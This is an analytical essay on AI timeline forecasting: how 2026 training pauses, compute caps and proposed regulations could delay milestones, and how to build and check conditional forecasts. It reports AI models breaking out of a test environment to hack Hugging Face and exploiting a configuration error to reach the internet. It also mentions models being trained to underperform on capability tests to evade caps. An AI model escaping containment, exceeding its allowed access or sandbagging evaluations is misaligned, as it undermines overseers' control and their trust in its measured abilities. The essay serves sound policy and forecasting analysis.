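In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first blocked research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed them again case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned run on hold. That run was still on hold on 18 August, when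 OpenAI published its account.

Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, evaluations and other research continued during the pause. The pause therefore resembles the lower rows of the first table, where researchers keep finding methods and chips keep arriving, and two weeks is close to an upper limit on the delay from the pause itself. Interruptions before and after the pause added to the delay. OpenAI mentioned "great cost and delays to frontier research" from moving its work to more secure systems, and many tasks were still waiting in mid-August.

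The second pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping. This pause was shorter than the first but broader, because researchers lost the help of their best AI systems as well as the training runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that OpenAI had AI agents attack its defences during the pause, and cut off internet access before it restarted.

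OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after it failed safety and honesty tests (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*). Its replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed in mid-November (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*). Customers therefore waited two and a half to seven weeks longer for a new model, depending on when in October the original would have appeared.

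That wait is a poor measure of any delay to an Automated Coder. A company can use an unreleased model in its own research, so a late release may not delay that research. The September pause instead took frontier models away from researchers, while customers kept the models they already had. Customers also eventually got more than a late release of the old model. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for its ability to speed up AI development.

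The two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. OpenAI's new safeguards may eventually delay research by about as long. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed for the AI activity it covers. If that activity takes up a third of research compute, the effect is like losing about 6% of all research compute. If compute triples every year, it grows enough to make up that loss in about three weeks.

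Anthropic reported at the end of August that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations. This again restricted only part of its training. When several companies pause at different times, their delays don't add up at the frontier. If two equally advanced companies lose two weeks and four weeks, the frontier is delayed by only two weeks, because the company that lost less time gets there first. A third company close behind would reduce the delay further.

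The leading companies seem close to one another. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5% on a test of professional work, though a score on one test can't be converted into a lead in months. The 2026 pauses probably delayed frontier milestones by a few days to a few weeks. Forecasters can ignore a delay of that size when their estimates span years. In November, Lifland and colleagues moved their dates earlier despite the pauses.

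### How much time larger restrictions might gain

Proposals for longer slowdowns promise anything from one year to thirty. They restrict different inputs.

| Proposal | Restricted input | Who is bound | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei's call to pace the frontier | overall pace of development | leading companies, then other countries | "extra year or two" |
| *AI 2040* | software progress | the United States, China and other members | 10 years |
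| Limits on the supply of chips | compute | all countries | 15 to 30 years |
| Domestic rules from the AI Futures Project | compute for improving AI, or AI help with research | American companies | about 1 year |

**Amodei's year or two.** In September 2026, Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. The evaluators would not slow progress by themselves, but they would let each company check that the others were keeping to an agreement. With coordination, a company that slowed down would not be overtaken by the others that had joined. The length of the slowdown would still be limited by the American lead over China, which allows about one year on the AI Futures Project's estimate. A second year would probably need Chinese restraint or a larger American lead.

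In the scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between governments delays superintelligence by ten years, to 2040. Without the deal, it would have arrived in 2030. The governments chose the length of the delay, which isn't derived from a model of research. The 2040 date holds only if the deal does and nobody builds superintelligence in secret.

A reader asked why a secret project would need more than a decade for what looked like one year of remaining work. The authors answered that it would have the equivalent of perhaps 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, when the world had about 200 million and used half of them for AI research. Their factor of 5 gives a rough check. If a leading company would have had a fifth of that research compute, or 20 million chips, the secret project has one-fortieth as much. That makes progress about 13 times slower, so one year of work takes about 13 years. Secret access to better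 algorithms or a larger hidden stock of chips would shorten this.

Another commenter on the plan would let algorithms improve but severely restrict the supply of compute, and thinks this alone might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Suppose superintelligence is one year away in the ordinary forecast and two years away if compute and staff stop growing. A 15-year delay then requires progress 8 times slower than in the two-year case, and a 30-year delay requires it to be 15.5 times slower. With the exponent that turns a tenfold compute cut into a sixfold slowdown, the formulas for compute cuts give required cuts of about 15-fold and 34-fold.

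A ban on new data centres this late would fall far short, because stopping growth adds only one year in this example. Governments would have to take away most existing chips or begin many years earlier. A ban on chip production would also gradually reduce the number of chips in use as they wear out. The critic who favours dismantling the supply chain believes that most fail after about five years of use.

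The American domestic proposals of August 2026 start with a temporary pause, such as a rule that companies use all their compute to serve customers. Companies would keep their income but have no compute left for training. This pause would leave a small overhang, because people could still make existing models cheaper to run and companies might generate training data in advance.

A second option requires companies to devote at least 70% of their compute to outside customers and at least 25% to safety research that they must publish. This leaves at most 5% for making AI more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes that the safety research would help capabilities as much as another 5% of compute, so the effective share is 10%. For a company that previously devoted half its compute to improving AI, that is a fivefold cut.

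The slowdown factor doesn't apply here, because total compute keeps growing. If the total triples every year, 10% of it will equal 50% of the original total after about 18 months. The rule can't delay a milestone by more than that unless its effect on investment also slows compute growth, or the government tightens the shares. The group proposes adjusting the shares as capabilities change. It also notes that most of the time gained from a constant share comes at lower capability levels, before the period when the group thinks extra time is most valuable.

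A third option lets companies use AI in research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. How much this slows progress depends on how quickly AI is improving. If the speedup from AI doubles every six months, a nine-month-old model initially provides about 2.8 times less speedup than the newest one. If it doubles every two years, the older model provides only 1.3 times less. These gaps shrink as the rule slows AI's improvement. The rule would do little if takeoff were already slow, so people who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object to it.

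Finally, the government could cap risk instead of pace, at about 1% per company per month. The delay then depends on how long each company needs to show that its next step is safe. The group's illustrative figures are a 75% chance of irreversible AI takeover at full speed and around 40% under the cap. With three companies each at 1% a month, the total risk reaches 40% after 17 months, about as long as the group expects a full-speed takeoff to last. If the cap stretched takeoff to 30 months, the total could reach 60%, so a longer delay needs a stricter monthly limit to keep the total at 40%.

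### How a fixed compute cap wears out

Some caps apply to the size of a training run. Developers can keep advancing under such a cap by improving their software. Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute that the largest permitted run achieves today:

time until the cap fails = 3 OOMs ÷ yearly software progress in OOMs

With a 3.5-fold improvement each year (0.54 OOMs), developers reach the milestone within the cap after five and a half years. With a tenfold improvement each year, they need three years. With a 1.5-fold improvement each year, which is the estimate for small training runs, they need 17 years.

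The slow figure could apply if much of the measured progress depends on scale, which Epoch AI considers possible. Better training data could still make the cap less effective over time. A cap on training runs does not limit experiments, so developers might also move chips from training to experiments and improve software faster than before.

If progress is 3.5-fold per year, the cap would have to fall 3.5-fold every year to stay equally restrictive. After five years it would be 525 times lower, and a limit first set at the output of 100,000 chips would apply to clusters of 190, which are much harder for inspectors to find. This is one reason to cap measured capability, or to adjust compute limits in response to it, as the AI Futures Project recommends. Companies could respond by training models to underperform on the tests, so auditors would need access to the models and to the training process.

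### Whether rules on research can do more than halve its speed

The critic who wants to dismantle the chip supply chain doubts that governments can slow software progress much in any other way. Suppose a company publishes a vague paper on a training method, and its models seem to get slightly smarter. Regulators in other countries hear complaints, but they have few staff and many other problems. By the time they raise the matter, companies in several countries have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic crisis over a small improvement. The critic expects rules on software to slow progress by at most about a factor of two and to favour the companies and countries most willing to evade them.

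The timetable in *AI 2040* would fail if the restriction only halved the speed of research. A final stretch of one year would then take two, a delay of one year. A ten-year delay would require research to run about eleven times slower. Rapid growth in compute would also counteract the restriction, since ten times the compute speeds up the final stretch more than a twofold limit slows it.

The plan's proponents reply that it doesn't depend on officials judging one paper at a time. Companies would have to publish their research, so a company that paid for an advance would share the benefit with every competitor and have less reason to invest. Some readers doubt this, because researchers like to publish and open publication might attract more of them. One co-author found that objection compelling and conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

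The regulation includes limits on hardware use. *AI 2040* proposes refitting data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. Inspectors could check this without understanding any algorithm. The critic's estimate is plausible for rules that require officials to recognise a dangerous idea, but it applies less to a rule that removes nine-tenths of the compute available for experiments. The effect of such a rule depends on the same elasticities as any other compute cut. Forecasters should therefore ask what inspectors will check before choosing a slowdown factor for a proposed rule.

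## Stating the result as a range and checking it later

Every published date for a milestone depends on an assumption about what might hold development back. The AI Futures Project did not make its forecasts conditional on development going as fast as is technically feasible until August 2026. Before then, its supplementary materials implied that the forecasts allowed for government intervention and other non-technical slowdowns, but the forecasters had hardly thought about whether they did, and some of them assumed the opposite. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026) still described the final forecasts as predictions of what will happen in the world.

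Metaculus, an online platform that combines forecasts from many people, asks when the first general AI system will be "devised, tested, and publicly announced". The question is unconditional, so a careful forecaster will already have allowed for regulation, pauses and funding crises. The forecast date is for the public announcement, which may come months after a company has the system. In October 2026 the median forecast was November 2030.

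In the Forecasting Research Institute's June 2026 report, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the AI expert panel's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050. That date assumes AGI arrives before 2100, and the panel's median probability of that was 80%. Together, these answers imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the median without the condition would be later than 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is also demanding, since it requires AI to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

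The 20-year gap between Metaculus and the panel therefore comes partly from real disagreement and partly from differences in definitions and conditions. A forecaster can add a slowdown to the AI Futures Project's dates unless the model already projects it, as it does slower growth in compute. Adding a possible pause to the Metaculus date counts the pause twice, and a forecaster can't correct for this because Metaculus doesn't publish how much delay its users allowed for.

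### From a conditional forecast to an unconditional one

If p is the chance of a slowdown, the unconditional forecast is a mixture of two conditional ones:

chance of arrival by a date = (1 − p) × chance without the slowdown + p × chance with it

Suppose that if nothing slows research down, the wait for a milestone is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 years. Suppose also that there is a 30% chance that research becomes three times slower after a year and a half. If it does, waits of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 years become 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12 years.

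| | No slowdown | 30% chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 1 year | 1 year |
| Median | 3 years | 3 years |
| Mean | 3 years | 4.0 years |
| 90th percentile | 5 years | 9 years |
| Chance of waiting more than 5 years | 0% | 18% |

The mean rises by almost a year, but the median doesn't move. A median depends only on how much probability lies on each side of it. Most of the added delay falls on cases already at or beyond the median, and delaying those further doesn't change it. In this example, the median stays at three years until the chance of a slowdown exceeds 50%.

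Using whole years exaggerates the effect slightly. If the wait can be any length between 0.5 and 5.5 years, the same slowdown moves the median from 3 years to 3.4 and the 90th percentile from 5 years to 8.5.

A useful forecast gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, and the chance that the milestone has not arrived by some date that matters for planning. It should also give the probability of a slowdown, p, separately from the forecasts with and without one, so that readers can substitute their own value of p. The mean is a poor headline figure because any chance that the milestone never arrives makes it infinite.

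Keeping the conditional forecasts also prevents a mistake later. If the slowdown in the example begins, the mean wait becomes 6.2 years. A forecaster who has kept only the unconditional mean of 4.0 years, and applies the threefold slowdown to the time remaining after a year and a half, gets 8.9 years. That is almost three years too long, because the 4.0-year mean already included a 30% chance of the slowdown.

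#### Comparing the same statistic

Measuring a delay also requires two figures of the same kind. In the winter of 2025–26, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. According to the AI Futures Project, the newspapers had compared the single most likely year in the old forecast with a central estimate from the new model. Forecasts of this kind have a long late tail, so the most likely year comes well before the median, and switching from one to the other looks like a delay even if the forecast hasn't changed. Some articles also attributed Lifland's inputs to Kokotajlo, because the model's website displayed them by default. Kokotajlo's median for AGI did move later, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, but by less than the articles implied.

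A model can also produce two different central dates, one from a single run with every input at its median and another from the median result of thousands of runs with varied inputs. The project says these sometimes differ significantly, so both sides of a comparison should use the same method.

### Drawing the slowdown factor and the remaining time together

For a compute cut, the slowdown factor N and the remaining time both depend on how fast software is improving. Fast software progress shortens the remaining time and also lowers N. A forecaster who is unsure of both N and the remaining time would therefore be wrong to draw each independently from its own range and multiply them.

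The next table shows a milestone that needs a tenfold improvement in software while compute stays constant. The values of N are the earlier estimates for a tenfold cut when the elasticity a is 0.5. A simplifying assumption is that software keeps improving at its present rate if there is no cut.

| Software growth per year | Wait without the cut | N | Wait with the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3.3 years | 5.7 | 19 years |
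| 3.5-fold | 1.8 years | 4.8 | 9 years |
| 10-fold | 1 year | 4.2 | 4 years |

If the three growth rates are equally likely, waits of 4 and 19 years each have a one-in-three chance. Drawing N and the remaining time separately would cut each chance to one in nine. It would often pair a short remaining time with a large N, or a long one with a small N, making the range look narrower than it is. The mean would hardly change, at 10.6 years when they are drawn together and 10.1 when they are drawn separately.

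The date of one milestone is also linked to the gap before the next. In the AI Futures Project's model, an early Automated Coder tends to be followed by a fast takeoff. In December 2025 Kokotajlo was not sure this was right, and thought a late takeoff might be extremely fast. A lot of compute would have accumulated by then, and the methods that first reached the milestone would probably use it inefficiently, leaving room for quick gains. If he is right, a slowdown before the Automated Coder could shorten the stage that follows.

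Halstead's August forecast shows how to change one part of a forecast without breaking such links. He wanted later dates for the Automated Coder than the model gave, so he gave more weight to simulations in which it arrived late, rather than adding a fixed delay to every date. Each simulation kept its own takeoff, so the forecast for the next milestone stayed consistent with the later Automated Coder dates.

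### Adjustments by judgement

The project's forecasters adjust their model's output for things the model leaves out before publishing their final view. These adjustments can be as large as the delay from a slowdown.

| Forecaster | Main reason | Change to the model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, April 2025 | Unknown errors in the model | Superhuman coder in 2030 instead of December 2028 |
| Lifland, January 2026 | Unknown errors in the model | Automated Coder 1.5 years later |
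| Lifland, January 2026 | AI automates chip design, chip production and the wider economy | Top-Expert-Dominating AI 1.5 years earlier |
| Kokotajlo, December 2025 | Caution, set against private information pointing to earlier dates | Same median, wider range on both sides |
| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | Several methods agree, including the pace of *AI 2027* | Automated Coder one month earlier, slightly narrower range |
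| Halstead, August 2026 | Unknown factors, and the risk that AI's trustworthiness limits its usefulness | Automated Coder by January 2030: 60% instead of 70%; by January 2035: 80% instead of nearly 90% |

Lifland's two adjustments in January put his medians for the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI three years closer together than the model's. Anyone who applies a slowdown to the gap between these milestones should therefore say whether they are using the model's gap or Lifland's. Halstead's seemingly modest adjustment roughly doubles the chance that the Automated Coder arrives after January 2035.

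In August, Lifland again moved his Automated Coder forecast later to allow for unknown errors, but by less than in 2025, because the newer model has had more testing. His other main reason was that the model implicitly assumes training data improves in proportion to algorithms. He guesses that modelling data separately would make his dates a bit later, at least if companies can't rely fully on AI-generated data.

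Halstead also had reasons to expect earlier dates. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, at least on tasks with checkable answers. The forecasting model's compute projections dated from December 2025, and he had since come to expect more investment. Overall, he still moved his forecast later.

To allow for AI that speeds up chip production, Halstead also limited how long the step from the Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI could take. Each simulation had an equal chance of a limit of two, five or ten years, or no limit. The limit would partly cancel a slowdown applied before it, because a quarter of the simulations would still finish the step within two years however slowly research went. A forecaster studying slow research has to remove the limit or apply the slowdown after it.

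### How forecasts have moved

Past revisions give a rough idea of how far a date can shift for reasons unrelated to any slowdown. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's model put the superhuman coder about five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had, using Lifland's inputs. The AI Futures Project broke the change down into rounded parts:

| What changed | Kind of change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
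| Time horizons at 80% reliability grew more slowly than expected | Evidence | 0.6 years later |
| Other estimates of the model's inputs | Judgement | 0.4 years later |
| Improvements get harder to find, and early AI systems help less | Modelling | 2 years later |
| Experiment compute became an input | Modelling | 1 year later |
| Compute and staff grow more slowly in the projections | Projected inputs | 1 year later |

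Only about seven months of the five-year revision came directly from new measurements of AI systems. Most of the rest came from correcting the model, so the revision is not evidence that AI research had slowed down. Lifland had distrusted the old model, so he had kept his own median later than its output. His forecast for AGI moved by less, from 2031 in April to 2035 in November.

In April 2026, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder moved back from early 2032 to mid-2030, and Kokotajlo's moved by a similar amount. One reason was new evidence that AI systems were doing better than the forecasters had expected. The other reasons were METR's revised task suite, which changed how the trend was measured, and Kokotajlo's lower requirement for the Automated Coder, which changed the target. The AI Futures Project didn't say how much each reason contributed, but the lower requirement alone would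 account for more than a third of Kokotajlo's move.

In August the project added the condition about technical feasibility, which makes its later dates hard to compare with its earlier ones. It also corrected an approximation that had made the model's dates too early. The approximation was that present progress was as fast as it would be without AI help, which became less accurate as AI began to speed up research. By November, the project had moved its dates earlier again because of measured progress at Anthropic.

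#### Metaculus and the expert panel

The Metaculus forecast for general AI has also moved in both directions:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | July 2031 | |
| August 2025 | July 2032 | November 2027 to December 2041 |
| January 2026 | November 2033 | |
| October 2026 | November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

The figures for the start of 2025 and January 2026 come from *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (Wiblin, 2026), and those for August 2025 come from *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Metaculus, 2020). Wiblin attributes the move towards later dates partly to disappointment with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Training on mathematics and programming had not made them much better at everyday tasks such as booking a flight. More than two-thirds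 of their improvement seemed to come from longer thinking time, and there weren't enough chips to keep extending it. Wiblin wasn't confident in this explanation, because AI companies have repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains. The move back towards earlier dates in 2026 suggests he was right to be cautious.

Between August 2025 and October 2026, the late end of the middle half moved over five years earlier, while the early end moved four months later. The main change was therefore that forecasters gave less probability to a long wait. The range also narrowed as the median moved earlier. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data would reduce its uncertainty, one of its forecasters expected that it would on average, but thought that uncertainty could grow if milestones began to look further away. Compute and staff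 will probably grow more slowly in later years, so the same amount of remaining work would take more calendar time. A real slowdown could leave forecasters less certain of the date even though they have more data.

The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress, which would make the panel's 2050 date look too late. But other forecasters have overestimated progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* discusses such predictions and concludes that forecasters as a whole shouldn't change their views much because of them.

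When benchmark scores rise quickly, someone who expects a long wait because they thought scores would rise slowly should move their date earlier, but someone who expects a long wait because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to real work has much less reason to. Epoch AI considers this a crucial difference between Lifland and Mechanize, an AI company whose founders expect a longer wait.

### Telling a slowdown from noise

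Revisions this large make it hard to detect a slowdown from the forecasts, so it is better to look at measured progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most convenient public measure. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the index was growing by 14 points a year, close to the AI Futures Project's figure of 15. If growth halves from 15 points a year to 7.5, the frontier falls behind the old trend by 0.625 points a month.

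That shortfall is easy to miss at first because scores jump whenever a company releases a strong model. At the old pace, releasing a model two months early or late changes the reading by 2.5 points. Suppose that readings scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, and that a reading at least 5 points (two standard deviations) below the old line counts as a sign of a slowdown. With the pace halved, the trend is 5 points below the old line after eight months, and a reading has an even chance of showing that sign. After 12 months the trend is 7.5 points below, and about five readings in six would show it.

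| Typical scatter of a reading | Even chance of detection | Five-in-six chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 5 months | 7 months |
| 2.5 points | 8 months | 12 months |
| 4 points | 13 months | 19 months |

The calculation assumes a value for the scatter and treats the old trend and the start of the slowdown as certain. If a forecaster instead fits a new line using only later scores, with one reading every three months, detection takes about 15 months rather than 12. A smaller slowdown takes longer to detect. If growth falls to 75% of its old rate instead of 50%, every figure in the table doubles.

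A slowdown in compute takes longer to detect than one that affects all progress immediately, because software responds gradually. Suppose compute had been tripling every year and its growth then halves, with training and software each supplying half of progress. If *a* is 0.4, it takes about 19 months instead of 12 to have a five-in-six chance of detecting the slowdown. By then, a milestone expected within a year or two may already have arrived.

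#### Other indicators

A slowdown could in principle show up about as quickly in METR's time horizons. If the doubling time goes from four months to eight, the horizon is one and a half doublings behind after a year. But the leading systems are now at the top of METR's range, where its measurements are unreliable. Kokotajlo worried in 2025 that METR would effectively stop measuring horizons by 2027, so nobody could tell steady growth from a sudden acceleration. He also noted that the way METR fits its curves can give a system a shorter horizon even though it did better on some group of tasks.

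Coding uplift is closer to what matters for automating research. If uplift starts at 2 and uplift minus 1 doubles every five months, uplift reaches 3.3 after half a year. If the doubling takes ten months, uplift reaches 2.5. Employee surveys probably can't detect that difference. After a year the figures are 6.3 and 3.3, and a survey could detect the difference if it asked similar employees the same questions both times.

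Companies can see all this before outsiders can. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* points out that public evidence may lag if companies don't release their strongest systems quickly. The public index could then keep rising for a while after internal progress had slowed, as companies released older systems. A delayed release could also make progress look slower than it is. Forecasters should therefore date each reading by when the company first had the system, if the company discloses that date.

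Spending and construction give earlier warning than test scores of a slowdown that begins with compute. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* lists tight regulation, a loss of investor confidence, and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. Most of these would show up in companies' plans before they affected test scores. Scores are still worth tracking because spending and construction wouldn't reveal a slowdown caused by software ideas running out.

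Revenue is a less direct indicator. In December 2025, Kokotajlo said he would treat fourfold growth in AI revenue during 2026 as evidence for earlier dates, and twofold growth or less as evidence for later ones. Stating these thresholds in advance makes the result harder to explain away. He also thought it more likely than not that benchmark trends would slow within a year or two.

#### Updating before the evidence is conclusive

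Forecasters don't have to wait a year and then decide whether a slowdown has happened. They can adjust its probability with each new reading. When a reading falls exactly on the slower line:

new odds of a slowdown = old odds × e^(gap² ÷ (2 × scatter²))

If the chance that growth has halved starts at 30%, and the scatter is again assumed to be 2.5 points, a reading on the slower line rather than the old one raises that chance to 36% after three months, 57% after six, 84% after nine and 97% after twelve. Each figure uses only the latest reading. The late end of the forecast should start to move with the first of these readings, even if the median has barely changed.
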